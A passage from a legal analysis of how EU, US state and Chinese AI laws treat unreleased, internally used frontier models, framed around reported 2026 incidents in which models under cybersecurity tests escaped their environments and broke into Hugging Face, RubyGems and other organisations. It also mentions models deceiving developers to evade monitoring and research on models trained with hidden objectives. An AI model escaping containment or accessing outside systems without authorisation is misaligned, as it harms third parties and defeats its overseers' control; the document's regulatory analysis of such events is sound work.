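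*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the Commission's AI Office and the public. This does not show that OpenAI accepts that the Act covers its internal models. A company may report an incident as a precaution, or because one of the other models involved was already on the market.

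Law firms have been cautious about the Act as a whole. Slaughter and May (2026) wrote in a September briefing that many of the issues that matter most to providers of AI systems and general-purpose models "remain unclear". This uncertainty gives developers reason not to treat the question of whether the Act covers internal use as settled, but it is not an argument against coverage. The most direct argument against coverage is still the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which treats systems and models separately.

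Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission fined a company over a model that was only in internal use, the company could challenge the fine in court, and the judges might have to decide whether Recital 97 is enough to support it.

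### Three cases

Suppose a Californian developer trains a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and builds it into a coding agent. Nobody outside the company can use the agent. The model comes from a new pre-training run, so it is not a later version of a model already on the market. How the Act applies depends largely on where people use the agent and what they do with its output.

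#### Engineers use the agent in Dublin

If engineers in the developer's Dublin office use the agent for their daily work, the developer has probably put it into service for its own use in the Union. If the office belongs to a separate Irish company, the Californian parent could argue that the use is not its own. But the parent would then have supplied the agent directly to a deployer, which is the other way to put a system into service. The Irish company would also be covered as a deployer located in the Union.

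Under the integration argument, the developer has also placed the model on the market. The model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the exemption for purely internal processes probably does not apply. The date Dublin engineers began real work with the agent would then matter more than the date of any public release. If the court rejected the integration argument, the agent would still be covered as a system, but the developer would have no duties for the model until it placed the model on the market in some other way.

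The servers may be in the United States, but that probably makes no difference because the engineers are using the agent in Ireland. However, Article 3(11) does not specify whether the location of the user or the machine decides the matter. It also sets no minimum number of users, so read literally, it could cover a single San Francisco engineer who opens the agent on a laptop during a week in Dublin. A court might not treat such a visit as supply for use in the Union, but the definition does not make clear how much occasional use is enough.

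#### Engineers use the agent only in San Francisco

If the developer blocks access from Europe and only its San Francisco staff use the agent, most of the routes to coverage under the Act fail. No deployer is located in the Union. The developer has not supplied the agent for its own use there, so it has not put the system into service in the Act's sense, and the model does not count as placed on the market under Recital 97. The statement that systemic-risk models are "always" covered would bring the model under the Act only on the broad reading, which conflicts with Article 2(1)(a).

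The Commission might still rely on its example about internal processes. If the agent maintains the software behind a chatbot that the developer sells in France, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to a service on the Union market. This argument works only if "use on the Union market" includes use in California that supports sales in Europe, which stretches the words even further than the Dublin case does.

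An agent that can change a company's code or attack outside computers poses much the same danger wherever the staff using it are located. An attack by an agent used only in San Francisco could still reach a victim in Paris. But harm to someone in the Union is not one of the four routes, so a developer can reduce its exposure to the Act, without making its newest models any safer, by keeping them away from European staff.

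#### San Francisco staff send the output to Europe

Suppose only San Francisco staff can use the agent, but they send the code and research results it produces to colleagues in Dublin, who build on them. This is close to Pistillo's example for Article 2(1)(c), and the developer is probably covered because the Dublin staff use the system's output in the Union. Recital 22 describes this part of the Act as applying to output intended for use in the Union. The output here meets that condition because the San Francisco staff deliberately send it to Dublin.

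Even if the Act covers the system, it may not cover the model. Sending a file to Dublin does not supply the agent for use there, so the developer has still not put the agent into service in the Union, and the integration argument does not apply. The developer could have duties as a deployer of the agent, and perhaps as its provider, but none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

A company with offices on both continents may find this case hard to avoid, because engineers often work in a shared codebase. The Dublin team may edit code that the agent wrote in San Francisco the evening before. The output route could even apply when European customers run a product containing that code, since code is a kind of content. A court might reject such a broad result because it would bring a large share of the world's software tools within the Act, but Article 2(1)(c) does not specify how direct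 the use of the output must be.

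## Research and testing before release in EU law

The EU AI Act excludes some research and testing through three separate provisions, though press reports often refer to a single research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes AI built solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes the work of developing and testing AI before it reaches the market or goes into service. Article 3(63) excludes models still in development from the definition of a general-purpose model. The differences between these provisions began to matter in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

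### What each exclusion covers

Article 2(6), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. It covers AI used as a research tool. If a university builds a model to study how proteins fold and uses it for nothing else, the Act does not apply to the model, even after the researchers come to rely on it. The exclusion also covers the model's output, so the university can send its results anywhere in the Union. It lasts as long as the AI has no other purpose.

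Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". The developer must have made the AI for science and must use it only for science. Recital 25 supports this reading by keeping any other system under the Act, even when people use it for research. A commercial chatbot is therefore not exempt when a biologist uses it to plan experiments. Pistillo argues that a model built for sale is not covered either, although Recital 109 might seem to cover it by referring to people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, because a recital cannot override an article.

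A specialised system built on a general model is harder to classify. A company might design an assistant for one scientific project and run it on a model that it also sells to the public. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the "or" could mean that systems and models are judged separately. The assistant might then be exempt even though the model it runs on is not.

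Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion covers commercial as well as scientific work, but only the work of making the AI. Recital 25 confirms that the Act applies once a company sells the resulting system or puts it into service. The Act does not list the excluded activities. Pistillo divides a typical development cycle into planning and experiments, pre-training, and post-training, such as fine-tuning and safety training, and concludes that the exclusion might cover all of these stages or only some.

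Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", in the wording given by Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A company whose model falls within this exception has no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, because the model does not yet legally count as one. Recital 97 describes the exception more narrowly, as covering models used before release for the "sole purpose" of such activities. An unreleased model that engineers are still improving while other staff use it to handle customer billing could fall within the article's wording, but does not fall within the recital's.

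| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) | Article 3(63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it excludes | AI made and used only for scientific research | Research, testing and development work on AI | Models in research, development or prototyping |
| Commercial development | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| When it ends | When the AI gains another purpose | On placing on the market or putting into service | On placing on the market |
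| Rule on real-world testing | None | Real-world testing is outside the exclusion | None |

Suppose a developer finishes pre-training a model in January, runs safety tests in March, gives engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on the model in April, and releases the model to the public in June. Article 2(6) never applies, because the developer always meant to sell the model. Article 2(8) covers work on the agent until April, when use by staff probably puts the agent into service. For the model itself, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) apply until June, or only until April if a court accepts that building a model into an internal system places the model on the market. None of the three exclusions would cover another safety test on the same model in July.

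The Commission's position seems to conflict with this timeline. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes its view that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The two would be compatible if a company takes on these duties by placing a model on the market, and must then be able to show that it also managed the risks during training. But on that reading, the lifecycle duties would not apply to a model that never reaches the market.

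### Scientific and product-oriented research

AI companies do a lot of research that looks scientific and ends up in products. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8), but the Act defines neither term.

Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its rules. REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives laboratory-scale experiments as an example and explains that conditions are controlled when measures are in place to limit the exposure of people and the environment. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further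 development of a substance. It includes trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions, scale and purpose. Under these tests, AI work would count as scientific research if it is small, contained and not aimed at improving a company's models, products or training methods. One example is the study of "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, to learn how the flaw arises and whether safety training removes it. Another is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs. OpenAI, for instance, trained models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the internal computations easier to separate. By contrast, finding a way to use AI chips more efficiently, or a training method that fixes weaknesses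 in current systems, would be product-oriented.

Pistillo also gives objections to both tests. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN and the Human Brain Project were enormous, and neither was developing a product. Advanced AI may be most useful to science in projects of that size, so a limit on scale could exclude the research that legislators most wanted to protect. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has no such limit, and its recitals interpret scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work.

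Purpose is difficult to apply as a test because companies can use research findings in their products. In basic research, an AI system might devise and test a new way for models to learn, and the company might then use the result to build its next commercial model. Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, whom Pistillo cites, also note that one project can have both scientific and practical uses. The exemption would be easy to claim if purpose were judged when the research begins, but if it were judged by later use, researchers could not know whether they were exempt until years afterwards.

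The phrase "controlled conditions" is probably the most useful part of the comparison. Quantity is a reasonable measure of exposure for a chemical, since a tonne of solvent can reach more people than a gram. It is a poorer measure for AI, because a small model connected to the internet may do more harm than a large one that is properly isolated. A court that relied on REACH could therefore give more weight to containment than to size. But no court has to rely on it, and Pistillo notes that "scientific research and development" in the Act may not refer to research on AI.

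On any of these readings, Article 2(6) is little help to a frontier developer that uses its internal models to design its next product. Calling a model a "research model" does not exempt it. The developer would have to show that it built the model solely for science and used it for nothing else.

### Tests that reach real outside systems

Article 2(8) ends with two qualifications. Research and testing must comply with "applicable Union law", and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act's definition of such testing is a poor fit for a cybersecurity test that reaches a real company, even though the phrase itself seems to describe one.

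Article 3(57), as reproduced by Eduverse, defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The purpose of the test must be to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For example, a company might try out recruitment software on real job applicants before selling it. Article 60 allows such trials, under a testing plan, for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, this framework starts on 2 August 2026.

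A developer whose model gets out of a simulated network and into a real one has not set up a trial of this kind, because the developer meant the test to stay inside the simulation and was measuring the model's hacking ability, not the system's compliance with the Act. The test arguably took place outside a simulated environment, whatever the developer intended, but a court would probably use the full definition because the definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Act. A deliberate trial of an agent on live websites would come much closer to meeting that definition.

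The definition also says that real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, "provided that" the tester meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60. This suggests that a trial that doesn't meet those conditions might count. That reading is hard to apply to an escaped model, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and a developer does not supply its agent to a company that the agent breaks into.

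Even if a court treated a model's escape as real-world testing, the Commission would overcome only the exclusion in Article 2(8). Article 3(63) has no matching exception for real-world testing, so an unreleased model could still fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. Its developer would then have none of the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

Other EU laws still apply. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, points to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say it did not want an escape, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one.

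### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The incident also affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that by 1 October OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems.

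The model with the broadest confirmed role was for internal research only. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes it as never intended for release. It is a good test of the exclusions because its developer may never place it on the market in the ordinary way. Soares also reports an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

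Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, which it notified on 27 July. Faisal names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and describes only the test model as unreleased. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such incidents, including one found after the first three. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test.

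Euronews reported that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. This is plausible for OpenAI's research model and Anthropic's internal test model, but doubtful for Opus 4.7. Pistillo had already listed Opus 4.7 in May among the models that Anthropic used internally before releasing them to the public. If Anthropic ran the test after the release, and the model was available in the Union, neither Article 2(8) nor Article 3(63) covers it, because both stop applying once a model is on the market. If the test came before the release, Article 2(8) may still apply. Press accounts that describe all the models as "in testing" obscure this distinction, because developers also test models after release.

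### The AI Office's requests

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed on 29 August that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

On 9 October, Virkkunen described the requests to the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", without naming any company.

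On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents. A formal request carries more weight than an informal question because a company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

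The Commission followed up in November. According to Uuk, it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen warned that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to happen again.

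None of this settles whether the Act covers the incidents. That depends partly on where staff used the models and whether any of the models was already on the market, so the Commission may need the answers to find out.

### Whether an escape brings a model within the Act

In a Euronews interview quoted in Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that someone has put an agent into service when it escapes during development. Scannell thinks the Act's drafters never imagined this problem.

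An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The comparison gives a regulator a good reason to want this power, but it is a weaker argument that the Act grants it. Article 2(1) does not list harm in the Union among the grounds for applying the Act. The nearest support is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which refers to a significant impact on the Union market. But that definition concerds the risks of general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) excludes models still in development from that category. A court would have to read a rule about effects into a law whose application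 otherwise depends on supply and use.

Gori told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend to a model that is still being tested, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, was more confident that the Office has the powers it needs, but he described the power to restrict or recall models as covering those "placed on the EU market".

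The Commission has other arguments that do not depend on the escape. If one of the models was already available in the Union, as Opus 4.7 may have been, the exclusions for development had ended. An unreleased model might also count as a version of a released one if both came from the same large pre-training run. This could apply to OpenAI's research model, since Huxiu notes that developers usually train existing models further rather than build frontier models from scratch. Staff in the Union may also have been using the research model for ordinary work, which could have ended Article 2(8)'s protection for the system built on it.

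These arguments are stronger than the laboratory comparison because they rely on events that the Act recognises as triggers, but they cover fewer cases. If a model came from a new pre-training run and staff had used it only in tests, none of the arguments would apply, however much damage it did after escaping.

The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, but this achieves little if the model was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Regulators could also clarify which measures they may require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed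 the problem.

### Whether developers had to report the incidents

The duty to report raises a separate question, since an incident can fall under the Act without being serious enough to report. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes at least one of four kinds of harm:

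- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody has reported a death from the Hugging Face incident, and a compromised hosting platform that recovers has not been irreversibly disrupted. The Commission would have a better case if the models accessed personal data in breach of data protection law, or if the damage to the company's systems counted as serious harm to property. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

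That could happen because the definition requires harm that has already occurred, so it would not cover a model that escaped and reached the internet without causing harm. Such an escape could still show that a developer's containment had failed, and a regulator might learn more from it than from limited damage caused by a weaker model. The Code of Practice may fill part of this gap, because its signatories have also promised to report cybersecurity incidents.

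The RubyGems escape gives some evidence of how the Commission understands the duty. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report on the incident. Soares describes that report as required by the Act, and if the Commission agrees, it already believes the duty can apply to an escape during testing. But no court has ruled on this, and OpenAI could reply that models under test had no provider in the legal sense.

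### Possible formal investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. It could open them in December or delay the decision until January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

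The people who spoke to Bloomberg also said the Commission might get around the research exclusions by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then judge how the company managed its risks, and would not have to argue that the escape itself brought a model under the Act. This approach is more likely to work when a company already has a systemic-risk model on the market, because the Act requires the company to keep assessing that model's risks. A poorly isolated test of that model or a later version would be evidence that the company had not done so.

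The same approach would be harder to use for a separate model that never reached the market. The duty to assess systemic risk applies to each model individually, so a company that sells one model does not take on the duty for every model it trains. To open a case about OpenAI's internal research model, the Commission would probably have to connect it to a model already on the market, or argue that OpenAI's own use had placed it on the market.

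## Making a model available to others in American and Chinese law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. In all three, deploying a model means giving outsiders access to it, and separate duties apply to a developer's own use. This avoids much of the European argument over whether a model used only internally can count as being on the market. China's main rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exclude in-house development and use.

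### California's definition of "deploy"

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access so that the third party can use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. A customer who sends requests through an API uses the model. Someone who downloads the weights can copy and modify it, and a software firm that builds it into an accounting program combines it with other software.

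The definition has fewer conditions than the EU's "placing on the market". It does not require commercial activity or a recipient in California. A non-profit that gave a frontier model to a university for use in chemistry would have deployed it, as would a company that supplied a model to a single customer under a confidential contract. Because deployment triggers a public report, the company would have to publish a document about a model that its customer might prefer to keep secret. It could redact trade secrets, but it would generally have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why.

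Giving a third party access to a model for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deploying it. The word "primary" allows some incidental use, but the main work must be on the model itself. Giving a chemist early access to design catalysts therefore falls outside the exception, even though the chemist is doing research. Whether a trusted-tester programme falls within it depends on what the testers do with the model.

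### What release triggers

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

Large frontier developers are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A system card that contains all this is enough.

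The duty also applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. SB 53 does not define the phrase, so developers have a lot of say over when a modification requires a new report. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides. The European Commission normally treats later versions from the same pre-training run as one model, whereas in California a heavily retrained version can require a new report.

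The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

### What internal use triggers

Under California's SB 53, use of a model by the developer's own staff never requires a transparency report. The law covers such use mainly through large developers' frameworks and confidential reports to the state.

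A large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models and reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or let staff use it extensively.

The act requires the company to describe its approach to this review and then follow that description, but it sets no standard for the review itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls the bill "very light-touch" and explains that developers need only say whether and how they manage these risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design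 their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and has government bodies check their claims.

Companies also get, in effect, the first chance to decide what "extensively" means. If a company's framework sets the line at 500 regular users, 400 engineers could work with a new model before the company held a review. The Attorney General could argue that 400 engineers is extensive use on any ordinary reading, but the word is undefined. A framework that required a review before any staff use would be much easier to enforce, because a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable for a penalty.

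A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule" in writing, and the act does not require the Office to agree to it. The Office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats this rule and links to a secure portal for the summaries.

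Summaries are due on calendar dates, so starting to use a model internally does not trigger one. If a company files at the end of March and the end of June, and its engineers start using a new model on 5 April, the Office may not hear about the risks for almost three months, or longer if the company files less often. The clause also refers to "any assessment", so it covers assessments the company has made but does not require the company to make one. Any such requirement has to come from the company's framework.

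The public does not see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. According to the Assembly committee, legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns.

The other duty that can arise before release is reporting incidents. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives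 its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report deception in a test designed to produce it.

These definitions fit the 2026 escapes poorly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident probably did not meet California's definition, unless the models also deceived OpenAI or the damage was far greater than public accounts suggest. Nobody reported a death, and breaking into another company is not the same as deceiving the developer. That the models were unreleased or under test would not by itself have ruled out a report.

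### SB 1047 and use before release

SB 53's predecessor, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have treated internal use much more like release than SB 53 does. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some fine-tuned versions.

The bill would have let a developer freely use such a model to train it, reasonably evaluate it or comply with the law. Before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related" to those activities, or releasing it commercially or publicly, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have used the model for those other purposes or released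 it. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using the model for such a purpose or releasing it.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January. In February one engineer uses the model to fix the company's billing software, by April most of the staff rely on the model, and in June the company releases it. SB 1047 would have required the assessment before the engineer started work in February, because fixing billing software neither trains nor evaluates the model. Under SB 53, the company could do its review in April, when use becomes extensive, and publish its report in June.

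SB 1047 also included duties that began before training, such as writing a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as focused on obligations at the deployment stage. SB 53's clauses on internal use are the main exception.

SB 1047 set a low but fairly clear threshold. A company would have had to decide only whether the work had some purpose beyond the permitted ones, not how much use counted as extensive. The drawback was that a brief practical trial could have triggered the full assessment. A developer that used one model to generate training data for the next would probably have needed the assessment too, since that work trains a different model.

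### New York's two definitions

New York's legislature first passed a broad definition of "deploy" and then replaced it with California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "deploy" to include both using a frontier model and making it foreseeably available to third parties. Before doing either, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

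A company that gave its engineers an unreleased coding model would therefore have deployed it. The definition made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", for evaluating that model "or other frontier models", and for complying with the law. Only the evaluation exception explicitly extended to other models, so a company could have used one model to test another without deploying it, but the exceptions did not clearly cover using a model to write the code for its successor. The 2025 text would probably have counted much use of AI to speed up AI research as deployment.

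Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025. She had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives both dates. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one. The new text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as SB 53 does, with the same exception, and no longer bans deploying unreasonably risky models.

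Large developers will have the same kinds of duties for internal use as in California, but less control over the timing. They will have to send the summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

Developing or using a model can also trigger a separate duty to register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Training a model in New York counts as developing it there, and running an unreleased model for staff in Manhattan presumably counts as operating it. But the statement lists only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the risks of its models, and the company does not have to file another each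 time its staff start using a new model.

New York may settle some of the unclear terms sooner than California. Its office can make rules to implement the act, and those rules could define "extensively". In California, the Department of Technology must review certain definitions every year, but "deploy" is not one of them, and the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

### Illinois

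Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two state laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised. According to the same source, the Illinois provisions on disclosure statements and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028.

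The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Its exception covers "researching" the model as well as developing or evaluating it. The exception would therefore cover giving the model to an outside academic who studies how it works internally without testing it for anything in particular, but not to the chemist designing catalysts, who is doing research with the model rather than on it.

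Illinois's engrossed bill also does not count internal use as deployment. It has the same framework provisions on internal use as California, and requires summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Large companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state must also provide a disclosure statement, which, unlike New York's, needs renewing every year.

The audits may add more oversight of internal use than of release, because outside researchers can compare a released model with its transparency report but cannot see how staff use an unreleased one. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and reporting provisions, including those on internal use, and can see unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer must then publish the audit report, with any redactions the act permits.

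The five texts differ as follows on whether use or development counts:

| Text | Status | Is the developer's own use deployment? | What own use triggers | What development triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The bill did not define the word | Assessment and safeguards before use; a ban if the risk is unreasonable | Safety protocol and shutdown ability before training |
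| California, SB 53 | In force | No | Framework duties and summaries for large developers | Incident reports |
| New York, 2025 text | Replaced in March 2026 | Yes, with exceptions | The same duties and ban as release | Incident reports |
| New York, amended text | From January 2027 | No | Framework duties, summaries and a disclosure statement for large developers | Incident reports; disclosure statement for large developers |
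| Illinois, engrossed text | From January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | No | Framework duties, summaries, audits and a disclosure statement for large developers | Incident reports; disclosure statement for large developers |

### Federal rules and the White House framework

The United States has no federal statute like these. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a compute threshold above which companies had to report on the training of very large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses.

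The Trump administration has instead set up a voluntary testing framework. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that a presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release. On 3 August, Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the administration had settled the details of tests of the most advanced American models' hacking abilities. The White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

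As reported, the request is for a preview before public release. Read literally, it would not cover a model that a company kept for its own staff or supplied only to selected customers, though the framework itself may be broader. A company that gives the government a preview for testing would not be deploying the model under the state laws, because the main purpose of the access is evaluation.

### China's Interim Measures

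China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to services offered to the public in mainland China that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop and use the technology without providing such services to the public there.

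The agencies added that exclusion after consulting on a draft in April 2023. Under the final text, a Chinese company can train a frontier model and let all its employees use it, or offer it only to people abroad, without coming under the Measures. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, can still apply.

Article 7 requires companies that serve the public to use lawfully sourced data and base models in training. As with the EU's systemic-risk duties, a company may therefore have to answer for how it trained a model, but only because it later made the model available. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing with the authorities.

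The phrase "the public" is hardest to apply when the customers are businesses. Under Article 22, supplying a model through an API is a way of providing a service, so a company can fall under the Measures even if it has no chatbot of its own. But suppose a developer supplies a model to one bank. If only the bank's employees use it, there is a good argument that nobody has provided a service to the public. If the bank uses it to build a chatbot for its customers, the bank is providing a service to the public, and the developer may be as well. Under California's definition, the developer has deployed the model in both cases.

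Later Chinese rules still focus on services. The rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, take their scope from the Interim Measures and two older regulations on online services. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a general article on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring but leaves Article 2 of the Measures unchanged.

### Who is a third party?

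None of the three American state laws defines "third party". The meaning is usually obvious, since the term covers paying customers but not employees. It is less obvious whether it covers companies in the same group, contractors, cloud providers and government agencies. The answer can determine whether a large developer has to publish a report or only cover the use in its framework and its confidential summaries.

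#### Affiliates

All three laws define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a common owner with it. But they use the term only to add up revenue for the $500 million threshold. This suggests the legislators knew how to treat a corporate group as a single unit and did not do so for deployment. On that reading, a sister company is a separate legal person, and giving it a model counts as deployment. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate boundaries when affiliated companies had used them to avoid liability, but SB 53 has no such clause.

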